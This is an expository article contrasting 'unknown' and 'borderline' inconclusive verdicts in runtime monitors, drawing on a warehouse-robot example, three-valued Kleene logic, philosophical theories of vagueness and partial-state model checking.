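# Unknown or borderline: two reasons why a perception monitor returns an inconclusive verdict

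## What are the two meanings of an inconclusive perception verdict?

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks a system against a rule while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads a trace, the sequence of observations or events that the running system produces, and issues a verdict on whether a specified property holds. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, presents the method as a complement to model checking, in which a program explores every possible behaviour of a mathematical model in advance. A monitor has less information because it follows a single execution, usually observes only part of it, and cannot observe what has not happened yet.

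Monitors often have three verdicts instead of two. In Bollig's version, the monitor returns true if the property holds in every execution compatible with the observations so far, false if it fails in all of them, and the inconclusive verdict "?" otherwise. One example in the notes is a system that runs uneventfully until exactly one of two signals arrives, an error or an all-clear. A monitor for the property "no error ever occurs" returns "?" until a signal arrives, then false if it is the error or true if it is the all-clear.

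The inputs in that example are clear, since an error signal has either arrived or not. Cases are less clear when the rule is about people and the monitor depends on cameras and laser scanners. The sensors may miss a fact needed to decide the case, or they may detect every relevant fact and the wording of the rule may still not decide it. A monitor with three verdicts uses the same symbol for both situations.

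### From sensor to verdict

Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse under the rule "whenever a person is near, move slowly". The operator has defined "slowly" as under 0.3 metres per second, so the wheel sensors can be used to check at any moment whether the robot is moving slowly, but "near" has no numerical definition.

The robot's laser scanner sends out pulses and times the echoes, while a camera supplies images. Perception software reduces this raw data to, for example, a list of objects that includes "person, slightly left, 1.9 m". Another step turns that entry into a value for "a person is near". A perceptual predicate is a condition like this one, whose truth a program has to work out from sensor data. Its value and the value of "the robot is moving slowly" make up one step of the trace, and the monitor combines them into a verdict.

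If a rule begins with "whenever", the monitor can catch a breach, but it can't confirm the rule while the robot is still running, because the robot could still break it. It is simpler to have the monitor judge at each moment whether the robot is breaking the rule.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with systems that compress images, video or laser scans into a learned representation, a compact array of numbers that later components use directly. In these systems, explicit quantities such as an object's position are often unavailable, or engineers have to build a special perception module to recover them. Writing formal specifications over such representations remains an open problem. The warehouse robot's distance reading is therefore a simplification, but it helps to separate the two steps where an inconclusive verdict can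 arise, which are estimating the distance and deciding whether that distance counts as "near". A learned representation may blur these steps together.

### The glass partition and the open floor

Suppose everyone at the warehouse agrees that a person at 1 m is near and a person at 4 m is not.

The robot comes round a corner beside a glass partition. The camera shows a person, and the scanner returns two echoes from her direction, one at 1 m and one at 4 m. One comes from her and the other is a reflection in the glass, but the data don't show which. She is near if she is at 1 m but not if she is at 4 m. The truth of "a person is near" is therefore *unknown*, meaning that the predicate has a definite truth value in the situation but the available information does not fix it.

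Later the robot crosses an open stretch of floor with a man ahead of it. There is no glass, and the scanner and the camera both place him about 2.5 m away. The measurement error of a few centimetres doesn't matter, because whether he is "near" is as unclear at 2.45 m as at 2.55 m. Some of the people who wrote the rule would call him near, and others would not. This case is *borderline*, meaning that the predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the underlying facts.

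Everyday sentences show the same contrast. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its article on vagueness, compares "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles the first sentence but can leave the second unclear, because "many" does not specify a number. Someone who has not yet counted is like the robot at the glass partition, while someone who has counted five and still hesitates over "many" is like the robot on the open floor.

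The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished vagueness from ignorance in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. He held that a vague proposition leaves some cases "intrinsically uncertain". The person interpreting it may know everything relevant and still be in doubt, because the way the speaker uses words never settled those cases.

Some philosophers use "borderline" for both situations. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question is determinate but the means of answering it fall short, from absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete. In its example, looking at a boy does not settle whether he is obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each method may decide cases that the previous one left open.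 He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle the question. It is better to call the relative cases "unknown" and keep "borderline" for the absolute ones.

What a monitor reports as "unknown" may never become known. Bollig describes a system in which an error may leave no mark that the observer can see, so faulty and faultless runs always look identical. The observer will never find out whether an error occurred. It still either occurred or did not, so it is unknown in exactly the same sense as in the glass partition example.

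A single case can also have both problems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that judging whether "Safia is tall" typically involves uncertainty about both Safia's height and the threshold for "tall". A robot that has to choose between echoes at 2.5 m and 4 m is in the same position. The man ahead is either a borderline case of "near" (at 2.5 m) or clearly not near (at 4 m), and the robot can't tell which from the scanner data.

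These definitions leave open whether a borderline case has a hidden right answer. Some philosophers think that it does, and that "near" has an exact cut-off which nobody can discover. The warehouse staff can recognise the open-floor case as borderline without taking a side, because they only need to notice that they know the distance and still cannot say whether "near" applies.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity and generality, which people often call vagueness too. An ambiguous word has several meanings, as "child" can mean anyone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can remove the doubt by saying which one she meant. A general word covers a wide range, as "child" covers both boys and girls, but it may have no borderline cases. A vague word has borderline cases even after the speaker has chosen one meaning. For example, "child" in the sense of a young person has borderline cases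 somewhere in the teenage years.

### Paul's height and George's marriage

*Borderline vs. unknown* (Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, 2014) compares the two situations in a table about four men.

| Name | Tall | Single |
|---|---|---|
| John | true | true |
| Paul | borderline | true |
| George | false | unknown |
| Ringo | false | false |

Measuring Paul would not settle his entry under "tall", because his height falls in the range where people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Ciucci and colleagues put that range at 1.70 to 1.80 m in one passage and at 1.6 to 1.8 m in another. The mismatch hardly matters, since they also concede that any such interval is more exact than the word it describes. George either is single or is not, because "single" is in no way vague, but whoever filled in the table did not have the information. In a database, his cell under "single" would hold a null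 value.

The contrast depends on what counts as a full description of the world. If "tall" can be clearly true, clearly false or borderline, then Paul's row is already complete. In the terms of Ciucci and colleagues, it gives complete knowledge of a non-Boolean description, meaning one that allows more values than true and false. George's row gives incomplete knowledge of a Boolean description, because it lacks a value that a marriage register could supply.

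A program could easily store both entries as "½", but that would erase the difference between them. Each column would still contain only 1, 0 and ½, and every calculation on the table would still run.

### One middle value, two readings

These calculations usually follow strong Kleene logic, which the logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938. It extends the ordinary rules for "not", "and" and "or" to a third value. With 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the middle value, "and" takes the minimum of its two inputs, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" subtracts its input from 1, so the middle value is its own negation.

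| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table applies to the robot's rule once "If a person is near, the robot is moving slowly" is rewritten as "no person is near, or the robot is moving slowly". Suppose "near" has the value ½. If the robot is driving fast, "slowly" has the value 0 and the rule has the value max(1 − ½, 0) = ½, an inconclusive verdict. If the robot is already crawling, "slowly" has the value 1 and the rule has the value max(1 − ½, 1) = 1, so the robot is keeping the rule whatever the value of "near". The calculation is the same at the glass partition and on the open floor.

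Kleene was studying computations that may run forever without producing an answer. Suppose one algorithm is working on the question Q and another on R. If the algorithm for R returns "true", then "Q or R" is true without waiting for Q. If it returns "false", the answer depends on Q, whose algorithm may never finish. From such cases Kleene (1952), in *Introduction to Metamathematics*, derived a condition he called regularity. A regular table may give a definite answer for a middle-valued input only where the answer would be the same whether that input were true or false. The strong tables give a definite answer wherever regularity permits one. Kleene's weak tables return the middle value whenever any part has it, so they would give even the crawling robot an inconclusive verdict.

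This reasoning is about missing answers, and it suits the meanings Kleene gave the middle value, none of which is "borderline". He first called the value "undefined", then allowed a second meaning, "unknown (or value immaterial)", which he said does not exclude true or false. He also described using it relative to a fixed state of knowledge, such as what someone knows after running the algorithms up to a given stage, which is close to the situation of a monitor partway through a trace.

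Other logicians did use a third value for borderline cases. Peirce's doubts around 1910 about having only two truth values were related to vagueness, and he sketched three-valued tables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. In later three-valued accounts of sentences like "John is old", there is a range of ages at which the sentence is borderline true. Kleene's tables can be used unchanged for borderline cases because they "do not force any particular reading" on the middle value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says. Ciucci and colleagues count representing borderline cases and reasoning under incomplete knowledge as the two main interpretations of Kleene's logic.

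The two interpretations differ in what a ½ rules out. A statement marked unknown may still be true. For example, the woman by the glass partition may be standing 1 m away while the monitor reports "?". When ½ stands for borderline, it rules out the other two values. Calling the man at 2.5 m a borderline case of "near" means that he is neither clearly near nor clearly far.

For some purposes the difference may not matter. A cautious operator could have the robot slow down at every "?", which would make both people safer. But an engineer who finds a thousand inconclusive verdicts in last month's log can't tell from the symbol alone whether to order a better scanner or clarify what "near" means, because the same tables process both cases and the same symbol reports them.

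## Does a borderline case have a hidden right answer?

The man on the open warehouse floor is 2.5 m from the robot. The staff know this and still can't say whether he is "near". Epistemicists, philosophers who believe in undiscoverable cut-offs, think he is on one side of the cut-off for "near" or the other. If they are right, the staff are missing a fact on the open floor, just as the robot is at the glass partition, and borderline cases look like another kind of unknown.

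The philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known epistemicist. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, examined defences of the view by Williamson and another epistemicist, Roy Sorensen, and dismissed them as "merely tours de force". Wright thought philosophers should keep looking for an account on which borderline cases are genuinely indeterminate. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, maintained that what people say with vague words is true or false, although in borderline cases they can't know which.

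### Why nobody could find the cut-off

Williamson starts from bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Suppose someone says that "the man is near" is neither. By the ordinary rules for "true" and "false", the sentence is true exactly if he is near and false exactly if he is not. So calling it neither true nor false means saying that he is neither near nor not near, which is a contradiction. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, rejects epistemicism but finds this reasoning "completely convincing". Anyone who holds that some statements are neither true nor false has to give up either those rules or part of classical logic.

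Bivalence implies the cut-off. Suppose people stand at every centimetre from 100 cm to 400 cm, and the first is near and the last is not. If each person either is near or isn't, somewhere in the line a person who is near stands next to one who is not. The ancient sorites paradox depends on denying this. For "near", its main premise is that if a person at n cm is near, so is a person at n + 1 cm. Applying the premise 300 times, starting from the person at 100 cm, leads to the absurd result that the person at 400 cm is near. Epistemicists answer that the premise fails at one step.

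One explanation for why nobody can find that step is that knowledge requires safety from error, as Williamson says in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*. A person who is right about a case doesn't know it if she could easily have been wrong. Varzi (2003), in the encyclopedia article *Vagueness*, states the resulting margin-for-error principle for "bald". For "near", the principle is that if someone knows that a person at n cm is near, then a person at n + 1 cm is also near.

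This principle looks much like the sorites premise, but it doesn't form a chain. If someone knows that the person at 100 cm is near, then the person at 101 cm is near too. But it doesn't follow that anyone knows this, and without that knowledge the principle can't be used to show that the person at 102 cm is near. Suppose the cut-off is 247 cm. The person at 248 cm is not near, so by the principle nobody knows that the person at 247 cm is near, although she is.

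A real margin would be wider than 1 cm. If it were 20 cm, people could know that someone is near only at 227 cm or less, and that someone is not near only at 268 cm or more. The man at 250 cm would not be near, but nobody could know it.

The staff have measured his distance, though, so they won't confuse 250 cm with 247 cm. Williamson therefore attributes the risk of error to the word. "Jack is bald" can be true in one situation and false in another because Jack has less hair in one of them. It can also change from true to false while his scalp stays the same, because people use "bald" in a slightly more demanding way. Williamson thinks semantic differences of this second kind block knowledge in borderline cases. If the staff's habits with "near" had been very slightly different, the cut-off might have been 252 cm, and none of them would have noticed. A worker who says "he isn't near" is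 right, but she could easily have been wrong about the same man at the same distance. Williamson also takes the number 17 to be a borderline case of "small", where only the meaning of the word can vary because the number can't.

The philosopher Juhani Yli-Vakkuri found a sentence that this explanation doesn't fit: "if people use 'near' in exactly this way, then a man at 2.5 m is not near", where the first half describes actual usage in full. In nearby situations where people use the word as they do now, the second half is true. In the others the first half is false, and logicians count an "if" sentence with a false first half as true. So the sentence is true in every nearby situation, but nobody can know it. Williamson accepts the counterexample but replies that the first half is not vague, so the whole sentence is borderline only because its second half is, and his original account still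 explains the second half.

### Who drew the line?

Varzi reports that the epistemic view generally astonishes philosophers. How could "bald" have a sharp boundary if nobody ever stipulated one? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, many critics concede that a hidden boundary is logically possible but think it would take a miracle for such rough words to sort objects so finely.

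Epistemicists reply that these critics overestimate how much of a word's meaning people decide. On Williamson's account, the threshold depends on the habits of a great many speakers in ways that nobody can calculate, much as the weather far ahead depends on present conditions. He also treats a statement as false unless something makes it true.

The default alone doesn't make the case unknowable. If the staff could tell that nothing in their usage made "near" apply at 2.5 m, they could conclude that the man is not near. Epistemicists also need the effect of usage to be impossible for anyone to work out, and the comparison with the weather is meant to show that it is.

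Some cases are too symmetrical for either reply to work. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, borrows one from the philosopher Robert Brandom. An isolated community discovers complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". The two roots have the same structural properties, so nothing the community does in mathematics could tie "/" to the root we call i rather than to −i. Defaulting to falsehood for both candidates would leave "/" naming nothing, even though the community's mathematics is sound. The example makes it harder to believe that usage always determines one meaning, but it doesn't refute a hidden cut-off for "near", which is much less symmetrical.

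Another complaint is that people can guess or fear things they don't know, yet it seems absurd to guess that the 400th hair is the threshold for baldness, or to fear having just passed the threshold of old age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an epistemicist's answer in terms of betting. Someone who bets against every candidate for the threshold of old age, one at a time, must lose one of the bets if people do become old, so she should give each candidate some small probability. This answer works only for someone who already accepts that one of the candidates is the threshold.

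Field mainly objects that epistemicists blur the distinction between questions that nobody can answer and questions that have no factual answer. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two sufficiently distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter. Physics may also make some details of a black hole's interior permanently impossible to know, though they would still be facts. Field finds it "beyond belief" that whether Joe, a moderately wealthy man, is rich could also be an unknowable fact once everyone knows his finances.

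Field considers the reply that knowing about the black hole is only physically impossible, while the concept "rich" rules out knowing whether Joe is rich. But someone might discover billions in Joe's Swiss bank accounts, so the reply has to be about people whose finances are fully known and middling. An epistemicist thinks there is a further fact about whether such people are rich, so failing to detect it looks to him like a "medical limitation on our part". Williamson's semantic margins explain the failure better, because speakers can't track how tiny changes in usage would move the boundary. But they don't give someone who doubts the boundary exists any reason to believe in it.

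### A meaning that nobody finished

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. One of his examples is an invented predicate, "nice", defined by only two rules. A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. These rules don't determine whether 14 is nice, so even someone who knows the whole definition cannot find an answer. Fine thinks that a linguistic decision could close such a gap and would extend the word's meaning without changing it.

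Fine first considers making "indefinite" a third truth value, with truth tables such as Kleene's. If a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" both have the value ½, so the strong Kleene table gives "the blob is pink and red" the value min(½, ½) = ½. Fine counts that sentence as false, because pink and red exclude each other. But if the blob is also a borderline case of "small", "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences join two parts with the value ½, so no table based only on the values of the parts can give both the right value. Fine calls logical relations between indefinite sentences *penumbral connections*.

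His alternative is to look at every admissible sharpening, meaning every way of making the vague words precise that respects their clear cases and these connections. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. This is supervaluationism. Suppose for simplicity that "near" has just four admissible cut-offs. For the man at 2.5 m they give these results:

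| Sentence | 2.2 m | 2.4 m | 2.6 m | 2.8 m | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is near | false | false | true | true | neither |
| He is not near | true | true | false | false | neither |
| He is near or not near | true | true | true | true | true |

On this account the man has no hidden status. (The same calculation works if the four columns are distances that a faulty sensor leaves open.)

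The bottom row has attracted the most criticism, because it makes an "or" sentence true when neither half is true. Fine raises the objection himself, using a borderline bald man called Herbert. If "Herbert is bald or not bald" is true, then one half must be true, so "Herbert is bald" is either true or false and Herbert was not a borderline case. Fine says it would be perverse to deny the force of this argument, but he thinks it equivocates on "true". If "true" means true on a single sharpening, one half is true and there are no gaps. If it means true on all sharpenings, there are gaps, and different halves can make the sentence true on different sharpenings. He compares this to saying "John went to the bank" when John has gone to the river to fish. That sentence is true on one meaning of "bank" and false on the other. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings, although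 neither half is true on both.

Not everyone accepts the comparison, since logicians normally ask a speaker to settle on one meaning before they apply logic. The philosopher Michael Tye objected that a sentence isn't already true just because it would be true however someone settled its meaning. Supervaluationism also has an odd consequence for the line of people from 100 cm to 400 cm. Every sharpening has a cut-off, so on the supervaluationists' view it is true that someone in the line is the last near person, but it isn't true of any particular person that she is the last. Critics think this asserts a sharp threshold and then takes it back.

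Williamson's argument for bivalence is a further problem for supervaluationism. Supervaluationists accept "he is near or he is not near". If they also accept that "he is near" is true exactly if he is near, they have to conclude that one of the two sentences is true, which leaves no gap. One response is to keep the sharpenings and drop the gaps. Williamson expected this and argued that it would turn supervaluationism into an epistemic view, which *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) disputes. Field worries instead that the theory may be circular, because an admissible sharpening has to include everything to which "near" determinately applies, and the sharpenings were supposed to explain "determinately".

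Fine later changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his work from 2020 denies that any single case is borderline in itself. Someone who judges the people in the line one after another has to suspend judgement somewhere, but she doesn't have to suspend it about any particular person. If Fine is right, calling the man at 2.5 m borderline makes sense only relative to a range of other cases.

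### A third status

In 1975, Fine aimed his criticism of the tables at people who think the middle value is a real status alongside true and false. For them, the case of the man at 2.5 m has a right answer, and it isn't hidden, because it is "borderline". This view makes it easy to distinguish borderline from unknown, as with Paul's height and George's marriage.

The difficulties come when we combine such statements. Dorr (2005), in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, gives the three-valued rule that an "or" sentence is true exactly when at least one of its halves is true. But if a man is on the border between tall and average, it is often safe to say that he is tall or of average height, even though neither half would be safe to say alone. Epistemicists can explain this easily, because adding an alternative raises the probability that the whole sentence is true.

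A third value also replaces one sharp line with two, since "near" must change from true to borderline at one exact distance and from borderline to false at another. Adding infinitely many degrees of truth adds more lines, about which the philosopher Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

### The identical twin and the snake's tail

Sorensen, an epistemicist, distinguished relative borderline cases, which a better method would settle, from absolute ones, which no method would settle. A murder inquiry might once have stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. When detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, they could settle some of these cases. Those had been relative borderline cases, and so unknown in the sense used here. No comparable discovery about the man at 2.5 m would tell the staff whether he is near.

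An epistemicist can keep a practical difference between unknown and borderline while treating both as ignorance, but the test "would any method settle it?" is not enough to mark the difference. No method would settle the case of Field's black hole if physics puts its interior permanently out of reach, and the same is true of the error in Bollig's lecture notes that leaves no visible trace, yet neither case has anything to do with vague words.

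It is better to ask why the question resists inquiry. Telling the staff every physical fact about the situation would end their doubt about the black hole, the invisible error or the woman behind the glass, but not their doubt about whether the man on the open floor is "near". Williamson can draw the same distinction in his own terms. The robot could go wrong at the glass partition because the woman might be somewhere else, which is a difference in the world, whereas the staff could go wrong on the open floor because "near" might have meant something slightly different. *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases* (Vecsey, 2012) makes the related point that, for Williamson, what we don't know in a borderline case is unknowable in principle, which is more than a lack of relevant information.

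So an epistemicist has no more reason than anyone else to keep measuring the man's distance. The theories differ more over what happens if the staff stipulate a cut-off of 2 m. Fine holds that such a decision can complete the meaning that "near" already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is stricter. Its example is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. A speaker can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but according to the entry, that changes the subject. An epistemicist would likewise say that the staff have a useful new predicate but still don't know where the old one stopped applying.

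The theories also differ over confidence. Someone who is half sure that each of two coins landed heads should be less sure that both did. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thought that vagueness works differently. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, people should be as confident that he is old and bald as they are of each claim alone. An epistemicist, who treats each claim as an ordinary unknown, would be less confident that both are true. Schiffer's rule becomes awkward when vague claims are combined with precise ones, because adding "and has an even number of hairs" clearly ought to reduce confidence.

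People can be wrong about which borderline cases are absolute. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from examples like this that nobody should give up an inquiry because the words are indeterminate. Few people go that far, but a verdict of "borderline" implies that there is no point in looking further, and sometimes it comes too early.

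### Is "I don't know" the right answer?

Someone who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" seems to learn that she doesn't know it is seaworthy. Most philosophers have thought it obvious that no one can know whether a term applies to a borderline case. Dorr denies this, and his argument starts from two questions about the same glass.

A woman can see a glass just well enough to tell that it is between 60% and 70% full. A man who can't see it asks her, "Is the glass at least 65% full?" She should say "I don't know". If he asks instead, "Is the glass pretty full?", the same reply would mislead him, because he would think she couldn't see the glass very well. A better reply would be "sort of" or "it's about two-thirds full". Her evidence is the same for both questions. In the terms used here, the answer to the percentage question is unknown and the answer to the "pretty full"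 question is borderline.

Dorr concludes that the woman's reluctance to say yes or no to "pretty full" has nothing to do with ignorance. He then shows that this conflicts with the common view that nobody can know whether a borderline glass is pretty full. On that view, if the glass were pretty full, the woman would be ignorant of that fact. By assumption she is not ignorant, so the glass is not pretty full. But the same reasoning also rules out that the glass is not pretty full, which contradicts the first result.

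One way out is to accept that she is ignorant. Dorr thinks anyone who does so must say that the glass is either pretty full or not and that no human being can know which. He finds this the unbelievable part of epistemicism, and he thinks supervaluationists who accept "pretty full or not" can't avoid it by adding that the case is indeterminate. He therefore does not assert that borderline status rules out knowledge. In his view, it is also indeterminate whether the woman knows that the glass is pretty full.

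Field takes the opposite view, that the concept of knowledge itself rules out knowing something that isn't determinately so, whether or not there is a hidden fact. Dorr accepts only that nobody *determinately* knows such a thing. In 2011 David Barnett went further than Dorr and offered examples in which someone knows something that is supposedly vague. Lee, in *Excluded knowledge*, replies that competent speakers would be ambivalent about any borderline question they considered, and that ambivalence rules out knowledge. Dorr can reply that the woman, asked whether she believes that the glass is pretty full, might well say "I do and I don't", which leaves it open whether she believes it.

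The fact that a case is borderline therefore implies ignorance only if we accept contested assumptions about both truth and knowledge. Dorr's observation about the two answers does not depend on those assumptions. Even an epistemicist, who thinks the woman is ignorant either way, can agree that "I don't know" would give the man a false idea of how well she can see the glass.

### The observer who looks away

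Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, makes truth depend on who is looking and when. In his model, a changing object, such as a man slowly losing his hair, is a function that takes an observer and a time and returns that observer's view of the object at that time. The function is partial, meaning it returns nothing when the observer isn't watching. The predicate "bald" is the same for every observer at every time, and each view either falls under it or doesn't. When an observer isn't watching, "he is bald" is neither true nor false for that observer. Tzouvaras proves that if "neither true nor false" counts as a third value, the tables for "not", "and" and "or" are exactly those of strong Kleene logic.

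Tzouvaras then assumes that some changes are imperceptible, so that an observer who watches at two successive moments gives the same verdict at both. An observer who never looks away therefore never changes her verdict, because each verdict matches the one before. If she called the man "not bald" last year and calls him "bald" today, she must have stopped watching at some point in between. Tzouvaras thinks this dissolves the sorites paradox, because the change always happens while nobody is watching. He consulted two specialists in attention and vision, who told him that interrupted watching is realistic. One of them, John Tsotsos, explained that the receptors in the retina tire if the eye stays fixed on one point.

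The model does show one way a verdict can depend on the observer. Two people with the same concept of baldness can disagree because they looked at different times, and one person's verdicts can depend on when she looked away. But Tzouvaras himself states that someone who watched without a break could not change her verdict, which is awkward for a theory of vagueness. A person who saw every grain fall would go on denying that there was a heap, however large the pile grew.

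His third value also doesn't fit borderline cases. It appears only when an observation is missing, so in this report's terms it means "unknown". Whenever the observer is looking, the model returns yes or no, and it would do so for the staff on the open floor, who are looking straight at the man.

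## If the same logic fits both, what is the difference?

Model checking often involves missing information because a system can have far more states than any program can search. Engineers often search only some of the states and then need to know which results also hold for the whole system. *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) addresses this problem with Kleene's strong tables, taking the middle value to mean "unknown whether true or false". Although the paper's mathematics isn't about vague words, almost all of it works for them too, so the difference between unknown and borderline must lie outside the calculations.

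### A model with gaps

A Kripke structure models how a system can behave. It consists of states, arrows from each state to the states that can follow it, and labels that mark every atomic proposition (a basic condition such as "a person is near") as true or false in every state. In a *partial Kripke structure*, a label can also be ½.

Suppose the warehouse robot repeats a route through a corridor, past a glass partition and across a loading bay. An engineer modeling the route knows the robot's speed in each place and knows that the corridor is always empty, but does not know whether anyone will be near the robot in the other two places. The last column shows the value that strong Kleene logic gives the rule "no person is near, or the robot is moving slowly".

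| State | Person near | Moving slowly | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Glass partition | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Loading bay | ½ | 0 | ½ |

"The rule holds everywhere on the route" takes the minimum of the last column, which is ½.

Someone who learns more can fill in some of the gaps. Bruns and Godefroid compare models with a relation they call the completeness preorder. A state *t* is at least as complete as a state *s* if it meets three conditions:

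- Wherever *s* has the label 0 or 1, *t* has the same label. Where *s* has ½, *t* can have any label.
- For every arrow from *s* to a next state, *t* has an arrow to a next state that is at least as complete.
- For every arrow from *t* to a next state, *s* has an arrow to a next state that is at most as complete.

So filling a gap in the partial model can't change a definite label, and it can't add or remove behaviour. A completion is a more complete model with no ½ left in it.

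Bruns and Godefroid proved that a formula with the value 1 or 0 in a partial model has the same value in every more complete model, and therefore in every completion. This follows from the regularity Kleene required of his tables, which give a definite answer only where replacing a ½ with 1 or 0 could not change it. "In every next state" and "in some next state" are regular too, because they take a minimum and a maximum respectively. Conversely, if every formula that is definite in one state has the same value in another, the second state is at least as complete as the first.

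Suppose the engineer makes the robot crawl through the loading bay too. The last row of the table then has the value 1, and so does the rule for the whole route. By the theorem, the robot follows the rule no matter where people are standing.

The same method handles states that nobody has explored. Bruns and Godefroid replace them all with one extra state, in which every label is ½ and the only arrow leads back to the state itself. The property "every path eventually reaches a charger" is then true if every path reaches a charger before it leaves the explored area, false if the robot can circle inside that area forever without reaching one, and ½ otherwise. They also suggest using the method for systems with variables that nobody can read at certain moments, which is closer to the case of a robot with a blocked camera.

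### An optimistic check and a pessimistic one

A year later, Bruns and Godefroid showed in *Generalized Model Checking* that ordinary two-valued model checkers can compute the three-valued answer. The engineer first rewrites the property so that "not" appears only directly before atomic propositions. She then treats "not near" as a separate proposition with its own label and makes two copies of the model, replacing every ½ with 1 in the optimistic copy and with 0 in the pessimistic copy. The answer is true if the property holds in the pessimistic copy, false if it fails in the optimistic copy, and unknown otherwise.

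In the loading bay, "near" and "not near" both have the label ½, and the robot is not moving slowly. The rule "not near, or moving slowly" fails in the pessimistic copy, where "not near" becomes 0, and holds in the optimistic copy, where it becomes 1. The answer is therefore unknown, as in the table.

Adding the third value therefore only about doubles the running time, since it takes two ordinary checks instead of one. For CTL, a logic for statements about branching futures, the running time still grows in proportion to the length of the formula times the size of the model. The 1999 algorithm ran both checks in a single pass.

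However, neither copy describes a warehouse that could exist. In the pessimistic copy of the loading bay, "near" and "not near" are both false, and in the optimistic copy they are both true. This does not harm the robot's rule, but it affects some other properties.

### Why "near or not near" comes out unknown

The smallest example from Bruns and Godefroid is a model with one state, an arrow from that state to itself, and one proposition *p* labelled ½. The formula "*p* or not *p*" has the value max(½, 1 − ½) = ½, so the check returns "unknown". But the formula is true in every completion, because *p* is either true or false in each state.

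This also happens with some sentences that are not logical truths. For example, "*q*, and *p* or not *p*" would be false if *q* were false, but it has the value ½ if *q* is true in the same state.

Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, trace the problem to the habit of saying "it is true" to mean "I know that it is true". If ½ means unknown, then 1 has to mean "certainly true" and 0 "certainly false". Strong Kleene logic therefore gives "*p* or not *p*" the value 1 only if *p* is certain or "not *p*" is certain, even though someone can be certain that one of the two holds without being certain which. They conclude that "unknown" is not a truth value, and represent it as {0, 1}, the set of values that are still possible given what someone knows.

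*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, by Godefroid and Piterman, gives a less artificial case. A short program sets x to 1 and y to 0, replaces x with 2·f(x) and y with f(y), and then sets x and y back to 1 and 0. Here f is a function on whole numbers that is unknown to the engineer. After the replacement, x is even whatever f is, but y could be odd or even. In the property "y is odd just after the replacement, and whenever y is odd, x is odd too", each half has the value ½, and so does the whole.

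But no function f can make this property true. If f makes y odd, x is even at the same moment, which violates the "whenever" clause. If f makes y even, y is not odd just after the replacement. An engineer who trusted the ½ might waste days analysing f.

To repair this, Bruns and Godefroid introduced *thorough semantics*. Under it, a formula is true if every completion satisfies it, false if none does, and unknown if some do and others don't. "*p* or not *p*" is true because every completion satisfies it, and the property of the program with the function f is false because no completion satisfies it.

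Finding out whether a suitable completion exists can take much longer than an ordinary check. In the extreme case, the partial model is one state with an arrow to itself and every label set to ½. Every Kripke structure is a completion of that model, so a program that can find a suitable completion can also decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, whether some possible system makes it true. Satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas that don't mention time, so no known method is fast in every case. For CTL, the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but only with the square of the number of states.

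The running time can grow even faster for linear-time temporal logic (LTL), in which engineers write properties of single sequences of states. Bruns and Godefroid originally gave an exponential bound for LTL as well, but in 2009 Godefroid and Piterman showed that the proof had a mistake. It used a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input, whereas the argument works only with a deterministic one. Godefroid and Piterman proved that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow like an exponential of an exponential. When n is 5, 2ⁿ is 32, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ is more than 4 billion.

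Those figures are worst cases in the length of the formula, which is usually short. For a fixed LTL formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model, and for safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens") it is linear. Godefroid and Piterman argue that this can take less computation than the usual alternative, which is to keep adding detail to the model. That process may double the model's size at every step and may never end.

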